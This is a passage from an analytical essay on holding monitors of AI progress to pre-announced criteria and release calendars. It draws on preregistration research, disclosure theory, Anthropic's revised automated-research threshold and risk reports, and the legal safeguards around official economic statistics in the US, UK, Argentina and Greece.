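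Registered reports are a stricter arrangement. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers then check the finished article against the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

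Part of that gap may reflect which studies researchers choose to submit in this form. More than half of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier work, and researchers may favour the format for ideas they doubt. Yet even among registered reports on new questions, only about half of the results were positive. The format both requires someone to check the study against the plan and removes the reward for a positive result. A monitor could let an outside body approve its plan and compare the final report with it. Removing the reward for a particular result is harder when the monitor cares about what governments do next.

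How detailed the plan is also matters. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues checked 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals for a surplus of results just beyond the conventional cut-off for statistical significance. Such a surplus suggests that researchers adjusted analyses until they crossed the cut-off or that journals rejected those that fell short. Registered trials showed no meaningful improvement over unregistered ones. The improvement appeared among trials that also had a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the variables and statistical tests in detail. Careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, so the plans may not account for all of the improvement. But economists can register a trial with only a brief description, so it's unsurprising that registration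 alone made no meaningful difference.

These findings suggest that publishing a threshold does little by itself to hold a monitor to it. The monitor also needs to specify the analysis in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it, and someone else needs both the duty to compare the monitor's analysis with that specification and a way to publish the result.

### Tests outside the plan

Even a detailed and well-enforced plan covers only the tests listed in it. Dai and colleagues give the example of drug companies, which register the trials they need for approval but can run further trials afterwards. Merck, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx, delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked the drug to heart problems.

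In one model, a sender publicly commits to one test and publishes its result. The sender may then run more tests in private and publish only the results it likes, but it cannot fake a result. The audience knows all this but doesn't know how many extra tests the sender can run.

In their main example, translated to AI, the audience can do nothing, impose moderate restrictions or impose strict ones, and the monitor values these actions at 0, 2 and 3. The audience does nothing if it gives self-acceleration a probability below 1/3, imposes moderate restrictions between 1/3 and 2/3, and imposes strict ones above 2/3. I assume that it picks the stricter option when indifferent. I also assume a prior of 1/2, so that 30 of 60 cases are self-accelerating.

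The monitor's best committed test gives a high result in 20 self-accelerating cases and 10 calm ones, and a low result in the other 30. After a high result, the audience puts the probability that the case is self-accelerating at 2/3 and imposes strict restrictions. After a low result, it puts the probability at 1/3, just high enough for it to impose moderate restrictions. The monitor's average payoff is 2.5.

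Now suppose that half of all monitors can privately run one more test, which always shows whether progress is self-accelerating. These monitors run it after a low result. If progress is self-accelerating, they publish the proof and get strict restrictions. If progress is calm, they say nothing and hope to keep the moderate restrictions. This reveals 5 of the 10 self-accelerating cases with a low result. In the remaining 25 low-result cases, the audience sees only silence after the result, and just 5 of these cases are self-accelerating. The audience's belief that progress is self-accelerating therefore falls to 1/5, and it imposes no restrictions. The monitor's average payoff drops to 1.75, and redesigning the committed test can raise it only to 2.25. Monitors without the extra test also do worse, because the audience can't distinguish their silence from concealment.

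The general condition depends on what Dai and colleagues call a non-credible belief, which is one at which the sender would gain by proving that one of the states still considered possible is the true one. In settings like this example, if the best committed test can leave the audience with such a belief, then under some forms of uncertainty about the number of hidden tests, the sender cannot get its full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium. If the test never leaves the audience with such a belief, the sender can always get that payoff in at least one equilibrium.

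The alarm in the 0.3 example passes this test. If there is no alarm, progress is certainly calm and the monitor has nothing left to reveal. If there is an alarm, the audience already takes the action the monitor wants. The same holds whenever the audience has only two options and the monitor always prefers the same one. If the audience didn't act after some result, but would have acted had it known that a particular remaining possibility was true, the monitor would have done better with a test that singled out that possibility from the start. Hidden tests are therefore most damaging when the audience can respond in degrees, as when a government can choose between monitoring, limits on training and a full halt.

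The damage depends on uncertainty about the number of tests. If everyone knows that a monitor can run exactly four more tests, it can prove that it's hiding nothing by running and publishing all four, even if the extra tests are uninformative. A complete log of evaluation runs, kept by someone other than the monitor, would prove the same thing without the wasted tests.

### When a sender without commitment does as well

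Arieli and Stewart reach a more optimistic conclusion from a similar setup. Their sender makes no commitments, designs its tests in private, runs as many as it can and publishes whichever results it likes, but it can't fabricate results. They show that the sender can still get its full-commitment payoff under two conditions. It must always be able to run at least one test, and the audience must have an available response that the sender never prefers to the actions it would get under full commitment. The second condition always holds for a sender that wants the same thing in every state.

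Their construction also applies to the 0.3 example. Suppose that half of monitors can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. The monitor picks a test that detects every self-accelerating case and gives a false alarm in 3/11 of calm ones. It repeats the test as often as it can and publishes a single positive result if it gets one. In a calm case, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3/7, the same rate that a fully committed monitor would choose. If the monitor had run only one test, a positive result would imply a 61% chance that progress is self-accelerating. The audience knows that the monitor may have run several, so it puts the chance at 50%, which is still enough for it to act.

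The monitor has made each test stricter to compensate for the repeats, much as a monitor with imperfect credibility writes a stricter official rule. This doesn't benefit the audience, because alarms are exactly as frequent and reliable as under the 3/7 rule.

The two papers differ mainly in how an audience may react to a result it did not expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main theorem, the audience may respond to any unexpected disclosure with whatever belief hurts the sender most, even if the disclosure is conclusive proof. A monitor therefore gains nothing by producing proof that the audience did not expect. In Dai and colleagues' model, an audience that sees a result incompatible with calm progress must stop believing that progress is calm. An earlier version of their paper adds that, under the weaker notion of equilibrium, an audience may not take the evidence at face value even after seeing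 every test the sender could have run.

Arieli and Stewart impose a similar restriction on beliefs, but they need a further condition for their result. If the sender has the same goal in every state, that condition is equivalent to requiring beliefs to be credible in Dai and colleagues' sense. So the papers reach the same conclusion about the alarm but different conclusions about the case with three actions.

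Dai and colleagues' assumption is more realistic when evidence is decisive. A minister who sees valid proof of self-accelerating progress will not conclude that all is well because the test was not on the agenda. But evidence about AI progress is rarely decisive, and Arieli and Stewart note that their restriction has no effect if no test can rule out a state. This makes their optimistic result more plausible in practice. But that result requires an audience that knows how often monitors can repeat a test and discounts each result by the right amount, which would be difficult for a legislature reading a benchmark score.

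### Anthropic's factor of two

The main AI example of a criterion announced in advance is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company has revised it several times.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research, or can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
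| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it refers to overall AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation |

Effective scaling here means growth in a model's capability from more computing power and better methods combined. By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to judge whether a model had reached the lower of the two original levels. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had partly avoided this problem by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more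 capable, whether or not the model had reached that level. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could refer to either aggregate capabilities or researchers' productivity, and the company confirmed that it meant capabilities. That may well have been its original intention, but the choice matters. By Cotra's very rough estimate, sustaining a doubling in the pace of capabilities after several months of faster progress takes a tenfold increase in labour, so Anthropic would have crossed its threshold far earlier under the productivity reading.

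The July version probably made the threshold harder to meet again, since the fastest sustained stretch of a period is at least as fast as the period's average. It took effect in the same month as the 15 July evidence cut-off for the next risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold first among the policy changes since the previous report. The equivalent in a clinical trial would be a declared change of primary outcome late in the study. Declaring the change is much better than not declaring it, but a reader would want to know how the evidence looked under the old definition.

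The revisions have reasonable grounds. Mowshowitz finds the newer definitions more specific, if harder to parse. He also accepts that a company should sometimes loosen a rule, because companies will write lenient rules if they can never loosen them. He objects to how easily companies change their rules when an event is about to trigger them. In an earlier case that fits this description, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections it required for more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025 and called it minor. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

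### What the company reported in August, and in November

Anthropic is most worried about a feedback loop in which AI research compounds and effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, according to the August report as Mowshowitz quotes it. The threshold of twice the normal pace is far slower than that, so the company treats reaching it as "a potential early warning" and not as evidence that the danger has arrived.

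The report also contains a more definite criterion for a different question, whether AI could replace Anthropic's research staff altogether. Anthropic's threshold is a score of about 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose the causes of research problems that the company has already solved. Its strongest model at the time, Model 2, scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the next most capable. Yet on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates the model's capabilities. Either way, an assessor who can choose between the two indicators after seeing both results has considerable freedom.

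Anthropic's central estimate of the factor was just below two, so its public "not yet" was not false, but it left out the uncertainty that the company had admitted in the private version of the report. Suppose the company put the chance of a factor above two at 40%. A government that wanted to act on an early warning at 20% would have acted on the private version and held back on the public one. A doubling was meant to be an early warning, and announcing only whether the central estimate has passed it defeats much of that purpose. A preregistered rule could have required the company to publish the probability itself, and then the gap between METR's figure of 1.97 and 2 would hardly have mattered.

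The public estimates that followed were no easier to interpret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Opus 5.5 (the report on the model's tests) and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Neither figure contradicts an August estimate of just under two. Without a single agreed indicator, an outsider cannot tell whether the estimates show acceleration, a different method or caution.

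METR published its findings on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it amended the filing in which it had warned investors that crossing the threshold might be imminent. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company now said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

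Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The July wording allows for this by counting expected as well as observed progress. That is sensible for an early warning, but the date of crossing then depends on the company's forecast, which outsiders can't check against its models' test scores.

METR's finding does not settle the matter independently, because its baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the 19 months to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that a slow stretch for Anthropic before then could exaggerate the increase. If AI was already speeding up research during those months, the comparison would instead understate the increase. METR also estimates, subjectively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. If progress doubled, AI alone would then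 explain a factor of 1.8. Anthropic decides whether that satisfies a condition about what is "plausibly" due to automation.

Crossing the threshold also commits the company to fairly little. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims it calls "ambitious but achievable". Mowshowitz lists the measures Anthropic plans to have in place by then, which include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. He considers them insufficient even if Anthropic completes them all. A mild consequence gives the company less reason to deny that it has crossed the threshold, which may have made the November admission easier. A threshold that required Anthropic to stop something profitable would be a stronger test of commitment.

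### Google DeepMind's "not reached"

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 4 Argon had reached neither of the company's critical levels for automated AI research. That verdict is harder to dispute than Anthropic's "not yet". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, defined the first level as AI having substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, but did not say by what factor. An outside assessor who calculated a speed-up of 1.97 at Google DeepMind could not say whether the company had reached that level, because "substantially" could mean 1.5 or 5.

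The second level is more definite. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. But a company could double its pace of progress well before any model met that standard. METR pointed this out in its criticism of Anthropic's February report, which had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Google DeepMind could make its first level testable by publishing a factor, a baseline and a required degree of confidence before it assesses its next model.

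## What does a fixed release calendar prevent?

A fixed release calendar names the publication day in advance, so it guards against the abuses of choosing a convenient moment to publish and of staying silent. Without one, Google DeepMind could publish precise criteria for its next model and still decide when, or whether, to report the result. The two abuses are closely related, since a monitor that holds a finding until after a vote is silent until then. Its audience should interpret that silence according to how likely the monitor is to have something to report.

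### What an audience should infer from silence

Suppose, as before, that the prior probability of self-accelerating progress is 0.3, and that the monitor prefers calm. With probability *e* it has conclusive evidence about whether progress is self-accelerating, and otherwise it has none. It can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, so it publishes reassuring evidence and hides alarming evidence.

Out of a hundred cases, the monitor is silent in all 30 self-accelerating ones, either because it has no evidence or because it is hiding what it has. It is also silent in the calm cases where it has no evidence, which number 70(1 − *e*). By Bayes's rule, the belief after silence is

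0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − *e*)).

| Chance that the monitor has evidence | Silent cases out of 100 | Self-accelerating cases among them | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 | 30 | 0.32 |
| 4/7 (about 57%) | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 44 | 30 | 0.68 |
| 100% (a report is certainly due) | 30 | 30 | 1 |

The last row shows the classic result of disclosure theory, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. They considered sellers who can prove how good their products are. The seller with the best product does so, and buyers then think less of every seller that has shown no proof. This gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to show its proof, and so on until only the worst stays silent. The result holds only if buyers know that every seller has proof to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company's managers may have no news and usually cannot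 prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can pass for those without any. The other rows of the table show Dye's case.

An audience that acts when its belief reaches 0.5 starts to act on silence once *e* reaches 4/7. The same calculation gave 4/7 as the minimum credibility for a working alarm. Below 4/7, hiding the evidence works completely, and the audience always holds back and is wrong in 30 cases out of 100. When *e* is 80%, the audience acts on silence and is wrong in only 14.

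The same analysis applies to delay. Suppose the monitor has a 10% chance of receiving evidence each month and would publish good news immediately. After three months of silence, the audience's belief that the news is bad has risen only to 0.37, and it does not pass 0.5 until the ninth month. A company with a share sale three months away could therefore withhold bad news until then without raising much suspicion. If a report had been due within those three months, its absence would have raised the belief to 1.

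That last figure assumes that a missed date has no innocent explanation. If outsiders think the monitor would have a genuine excuse one time in five, whatever the truth, a missed date raises their belief only to 0.68. They also need to know what the monitor wants, because a monitor that prefers action would hide reassuring evidence, and at *e* = 80% its silence should lower their belief to 0.08. A monitor can also publish on time but leave out the alarming test, so a calendar has to specify each report's contents as well as its date.

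### The American rules for economic statistics

US statistics agencies have followed a fixed release calendar for decades. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985), known as Directive No. 3, covers figures that move markets and that people use to judge government policy. There are now 36 such indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*.

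With its last report of each year, an agency must publish the date and time of every report due the following year. It may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must explain the change as soon as it knows the change is unavoidable. It should release monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe. Prompt release makes the figures more useful and leaves less time for leaks.

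The directive also controls who sees the figures before publication. The president receives them, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, as soon as they are available. Anyone else outside the agency can have them at most 30 minutes early, under conditions the agency sets. Government employees other than the agency's technical staff originally had to wait an hour after publication before commenting in public, which kept the release of the data separate from the administration's interpretation. The Office of Management and Budget cut the wait to 30 minutes in its *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024), citing advances in communication technology.

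Other provisions make the calendar harder to evade. For a monthly or quarterly series, an agency must announce a change of method at least three reports ahead, so it cannot switch methods because it dislikes the next number. It can issue routine revisions only on the regular schedule. Every three years it must report on how well it kept to its dates and prevented leaks. An agency that wants an exception must ask an official at the Office of Management and Budget. This is a weak point, because the office is part of the Executive Office of the President, and the president has an interest in the figures.

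### Early access in Britain, and what the markets knew

British rules on early access used to be much looser. Ministers, their advisers and officials could see figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) 24 hours before the public, so that ministers would be ready to comment. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) reports, based on freedom of information requests, that the number of people with early access to GDP figures rose from 10 or 11 in 2006 to around 50 by 2015. For labour market statistics the number reached 114. Campaigners recalled in The Conversation that they had collected 114 signatures for a letter of protest to *The Times*.

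In March 2017, John Pullinger, the National Statistician, reduced the number of people who could see ONS statistics before publication and how early they could see them. By June he had decided that this was not working. In *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS*, Pullinger (2017) concluded that the harm to public trust outweighed any benefit, and he stopped the practice from 1 July. Government departments that produce their own statistics could still give early access, and the Scottish and Welsh governments allowed up to five days of it.

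The Office for National Statistics still makes exceptions, often for the Bank of England before an interest-rate decision, and it publishes each one. Its list has three entries for 2018 and 2019 together and eight for 2025 alone. The older part of the list may be incomplete, but the number seems to have grown, and outsiders can see this only because the office discloses the exceptions.

Market prices offer a way to test whether early access led to leaks. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) examined second-by-second prices of stock and bond futures around 30 kinds of American economic announcement between 2008 and 2014. Twenty of the 30 moved markets, and for nine of those 20, prices began moving in the right direction about half an hour before the release. This early movement made up about 40% of the total. It was stronger for organisations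 not covered by Directive No. 3, and strongest where they sent figures to journalists electronically with only a request not to share them. But some traders may just have forecast the figures better, using their own data on sales or payrolls.

The British reform is a better test, because the release procedure changed while the statistics stayed the same. Before July 2017, the pound moved early for three of the four ONS announcements that affected it (inflation, retail sales and industrial production). On average, 42% of the price change came before publication. The pound did not move early for two private business surveys that also affected it but that officials did not see in advance. After the ONS ended officials' early access, the movement before its announcements shrank by about 94%, and prices reacted more strongly at the moment of release. Good forecasting cannot easily explain the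 earlier pattern, since forecasters had no reason to become less accurate that July.

Prices can move before news without a leak. *Why do government bond yields drift when news is on its way?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, traces a rise in British bond yields before news to the timing of government bond sales. But that is a general rise over two days, and bond sales would not explain why the pound moved up in the half hour before good news and down in the half hour before bad news.

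An AI company under assessment may see a draft before publication to check it for secrets. This gives the company time to prepare a response and, if its shares are publicly traded, gives its staff information that investors lack.

Someone also has to choose the calendar's dates. After ending early access, the Office for National Statistics reviewed its own calendar, partly because labour market figures came out on the day of Prime Minister's Questions, when members of Parliament might debate them before understanding them. It could consider this problem openly because the day it chose would apply to all future figures, good and bad.

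### The Federal Reserve's meeting dates

Central banks use calendars for decisions as well as data. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally holds eight meetings a year, on dates it announces well in advance. Before 1994 it did not announce its rate decisions when it made them, so traders had to infer them from the Fed's dealings in the money market. Since 2000 it has issued a statement after every scheduled meeting, even when it leaves rates unchanged, so traders don't have to wonder whether silence means that rates are staying the same or that a decision is still to come. The committee can still act between meetings, as it did twice in March 2020 when the pandemic hit.

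Fixed dates alone do not prevent leaks. Kurov and colleagues cite earlier research that found signs of informed trading before the committee's announcements between 1997 and 2013. The announcement dates were public, so anyone with inside information knew when to trade on it.

### When the calendar failed

A lapse in funding shut down the US government from 1 October to 12 November 2025, two months after the president had dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics following a weak jobs report. The bureau stopped publishing almost everything, including figures it already had or was thought to have. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded the release of the September jobs data, which she said the bureau had already collected, according to National Mortgage News' *Even as shutdown halts BLS data, hiring appears to be slowing*. The September report, due on 3 October, came out on 20 November.

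By the reasoning above, outsiders should not have inferred much from the bureau's pause in publishing during this shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *White House Worries About Impact of Economic Data Delays* (2025) notes that the bureau had also stopped publishing in earlier shutdowns. It also held back good and bad numbers alike. But for the same reasons, a government that did fear the September figure could have used the shutdown to delay it without raising suspicion.

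The bureau made one exception. Reuters' *US to publish September CPI report this month despite government shutdown* (2025) explains that it recalled some staff and published September's inflation figure on 24 October, nine days late, because the Social Security Administration needed it to set the following year's benefits. This report came out during the shutdown because of a legal deadline for paying pensioners, and the release calendar alone was not enough to get any others published.

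October was worse, because nobody had collected the survey data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists nine cancelled reports, including the October reports on jobs and consumer prices. The bureau published some of the missing data with later reports, but it never produced an October unemployment rate. Fortune (2025) had warned that this would be the first such gap in 77 years.

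The Bureau of Labor Statistics was missing the October prices it needed to calculate November's inflation, so it used September's instead, and April's for rents. When prices are rising, this method can understate inflation, and the effect on rents lasted until April 2026. The bureau used it anyway because its published methods already prescribed it for cases where no comparable prices existed. In *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the bureau explains that people might have seen a last-minute judgment as manipulation.

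The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee met as scheduled on 28 and 29 October without the September jobs report. It did have substitutes, such as the Chicago Fed's estimate, reported by New India Abroad, that unemployment was 4.3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then moved November's inflation figure to 18 December, after the committee's last meeting of the year. The bureau kept the original January dates for its next reports on jobs and consumer prices, but postponed some others until February.

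A body that monitors AI progress could fail in the same way. It may rely on grants that run out, or on model access that a company can withdraw just before a report is due. It can reduce the damage by collecting evidence well before the publication date, securing funding for the whole cycle, and stating beforehand what it will publish if some of the data never arrive.

### Calendars for AI assessments

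The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and its predecessor are the closest thing AI has to an official annual release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations back the project. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before an international AI summit in India. A summit is a useful deadline because the report's contributors cannot move it.

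The organisers soon found that a year between reports was too long. They issued a first "Key Update" on 15 October 2025, and PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) gives the field's speed as the reason. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report team's article in Transformer, describes how reasoning models, which were new when the first edition came out, had since become tools that millions of people used every day. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

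The updates gave governments newer evidence but did less to limit discretion over timing. The first came after more than eight months, and the second followed within six weeks. Readers who had seen no update by June 2025 could not have concluded anything from its absence, because none was due.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a tighter calendar. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it is launching a model. Each report must describe the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model publicly available on that date, and any internal model that the company has judged to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Fixing both the date and the contents makes it harder for the company to publish on time but leave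 out the most worrying model.

The three-month window still lets Anthropic time its reports tactically. After a report in mid-August, it could publish the next one at any time from mid-November to mid-February, before or after a launch or a share sale. Anthropic could easily prevent this by announcing the date of each report when it publishes the previous one, as American statistics agencies do.

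The reports seem to make information public that would otherwise have stayed private. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind after reading the August edition, in which Anthropic disclosed many things it had no obligation to reveal, some of them alarming. His revised view depends on the company not having silently left out the worst, which a calendar cannot guarantee.

Evaluations of individual models usually follow the company's launch schedule rather than a fixed calendar. METR, for example, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. Users get the findings when they need them, but the company controls the date, and the evaluations can miss a powerful model that the company uses only internally. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR therefore planned to assess each company as a whole periodically and combine the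 results into public assessments of the industry.

Governments can also delay a launch to allow time for assessment. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July 2026.

### Is a fixed cycle too slow?

If important developments are equally likely on any day of the year, an annual report describes them six months late on average, plus the time it takes to write. Planning alone for the 2026 safety report ran from February to July 2025. Anthropic's cycle is faster, but the next report could still come up to seven months after a development that occurred the day after the previous report's cut-off. If AI is progressing twice as fast as before, those seven months equal fourteen months of progress at the old rate.

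Measurements can also stop being useful between reports. In its *Progress Report December* (2026), METR described its newly expanded set of test tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of them. Its randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers had also become unreliable, partly because some developers withheld work they expected AI to speed up. A monitor that had promised to repeat either measurement every year might have had little to report by the next date.

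The objection is a good one against annual reports but weaker against calendars in general. American agencies manage to publish dozens of figures every month by labelling early estimates as preliminary and revising them on a schedule. A monitor could do the same with a short quarterly estimate and a longer annual review. More frequent estimates would be noisier, though, and a monitor publishing monthly would have many more chances to mistake a random jump for acceleration.

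The other remedy is to announce in advance what will trigger a report between the regular dates. Anthropic promises an analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

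Outsiders can check the first trigger reasonably well, because they can see the launch and test the model, but they cannot check the second. Its 30 days begin when the company makes its determination, and outsiders don't know whether the company has made one or put it off. An audience that thinks such a model unlikely will learn almost nothing from the absence of a report, as in the first row of the table.

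Anthropic could adopt the Federal Reserve's practice of announcing even "no change" by stating on a fixed day each month whether any internal model had met the trigger and whether it was still assessing one that might. The statement could be a single sentence, so it would add little to the work of producing a full report. A company that wanted to hide a dangerous model would then have to publish a false statement or visibly miss the date.

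## What can a law guarantee about publication?

Anthropic set its own reporting calendar and can change it, but a publisher cannot change a deadline set by statute. During the 2025 US government shutdown, one inflation report was published because of a legal deadline, when the release calendar alone would not have been enough.

Laws can protect publication in three ways, and a body can have one without the others. A duty to publish ensures that a report appears, but doesn't affect χ, the chance that the report follows the announced rule. Giving experts control over methods and content raises χ. Protecting their jobs and budget stops χ from falling when the findings are unwelcome.

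### A duty to publish

The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* set up the Statistics Board, now the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics and runs the Office for National Statistics. The Board may produce statistics on any subject, but the Act's provisions on production name only one series that it must publish, the monthly retail prices index. Whether it publishes other figures depends on other laws or its own decisions.

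The Act makes more use of duties to explain. Ministers can ask the Board to assess whether a department's statistics comply with its Code of Practice. They cannot withdraw the request, and the Board must publish the result. If ministers fail to ask when the Board thinks they should, the Board notifies them and puts the notice before Parliament. Ministers must then commit to a timetable or give Parliament their reasons for refusing. A similar AI law could require any company that declines an assessment to say so publicly and give reasons. Outsiders would learn more from a dated, explained refusal than from silence.

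The governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year, and the Treasury does this in a published letter that sets the target and requires the governor to write. The governor has to say why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it and how long it will take to correct. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor writes again. Mervyn King sent the first open letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1%.

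The Bank cannot avoid the duty by disputing the trigger, because the Office for National Statistics calculates the inflation rate. Anthropic, by contrast, decided for itself in November 2026 whether it had met its acceleration threshold. The Bank's governor still chooses the words of the letter, and the only penalty for a weak explanation is embarrassment. The duty guarantees that the Bank will explain the miss, but not that the explanation will be candid.

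### Control over methods and content

The international norm is the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under them, statistical agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, make their results available impartially and be free to comment when others misuse their figures. The principles do not bind governments, and none of the ten protects a chief statistician from dismissal.

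The United States has turned much of this norm into a regulation. Under OMB (2024), a statistical agency decides what to publish, what each publication contains and when it appears. Its parent department must let it publish without clearance from officials outside the agency. If the department distributes the figures itself, it may not alter them without the agency's permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) counts 16 agencies and units in the federal statistical system that have these protections.

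Inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, must check compliance with the regulation at least once every three years, but no review may take place before 10 December 2026. They must send their reports to Congress, and the country's chief statistician must post the recommendations that are fit for publication. The regulation sets no penalty for a department that ignores them. A later administration could weaken the regulation without a vote in Congress, although the 2018 law behind it would still require agencies to be accurate and objective.

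British law relies more on exposing interference. If the Board rejects the National Statistician's advice on methods, it must publish its reasons. A minister who thinks the Board has seriously failed in its duties can give it directions, but must put them in writing and publish them. If the Board refuses to comply, the minister can carry out the direction. The Act also bars the Board's Code of Practice from setting rules on early access to figures. The UK Statistics Authority explains that ministers make those rules by order, which is why the Office for National Statistics could end early access only for its own figures.

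### Security of office and funding

A statistician with full legal control over methods may still hesitate to use it if a minister can dismiss them in retaliation. The UK Parliament listed the grounds for dismissing a non-executive member of the Board, including misconduct, bankruptcy and long absence. The last ground, being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, leaves a minister some discretion. The government must also approve how many staff the Board employs and on what terms.

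American law offers less. The U.S. Code gives the commissioner of labor statistics a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and the 2024 regulation doesn't address removal. The regulation does require each department to submit a separate budget request for its statistical agency. If the department and the agency agree that the request is too small, the department must explain in writing what the agency will have to give up. The White House budget office therefore learns about the shortfall, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to cover it.

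### Argentina: on time and wrong

In early 2007, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC, and put its own choice in charge. INDEC kept publishing monthly inflation figures. For most of the next several years it reported annual inflation of around 10%, while private economists estimated 20% or more. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because a lower index reduced what it owed on inflation-linked bonds.

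A duty to publish would have made no difference, since INDEC never stopped publishing. Its statisticians had no control over their methods and no protection from removal. They were the first to notice the problem, and many protested. Provincial statistics offices kept producing their own indices, which showed higher inflation. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate.

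The government then punished those who had exposed the gap. In 2011 it fined several consultancies 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began publishing an average of the private estimates instead.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was the only critic that could hold Argentina to a legal duty, because its members are bound by treaty to supply accurate data. It censured Argentina on 1 February 2013, six years after Bevacqua's removal, and lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index. The IMF had never censured a country before. Outsiders with their own data had found the problem much sooner, so the legal duty mattered mainly because it put pressure on Argentina to correct the error.

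### Greece: convicted over figures that Eurostat accepted

Andreas Georgiou became head of ELSTAT, Greece's statistics office, in August 2010. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, had by then exposed years of misreported Greek deficits. That November, ELSTAT raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6% of GDP to 15.4%. Eurostat accepted the new figure and continued to accept Georgiou's figures without reservation.

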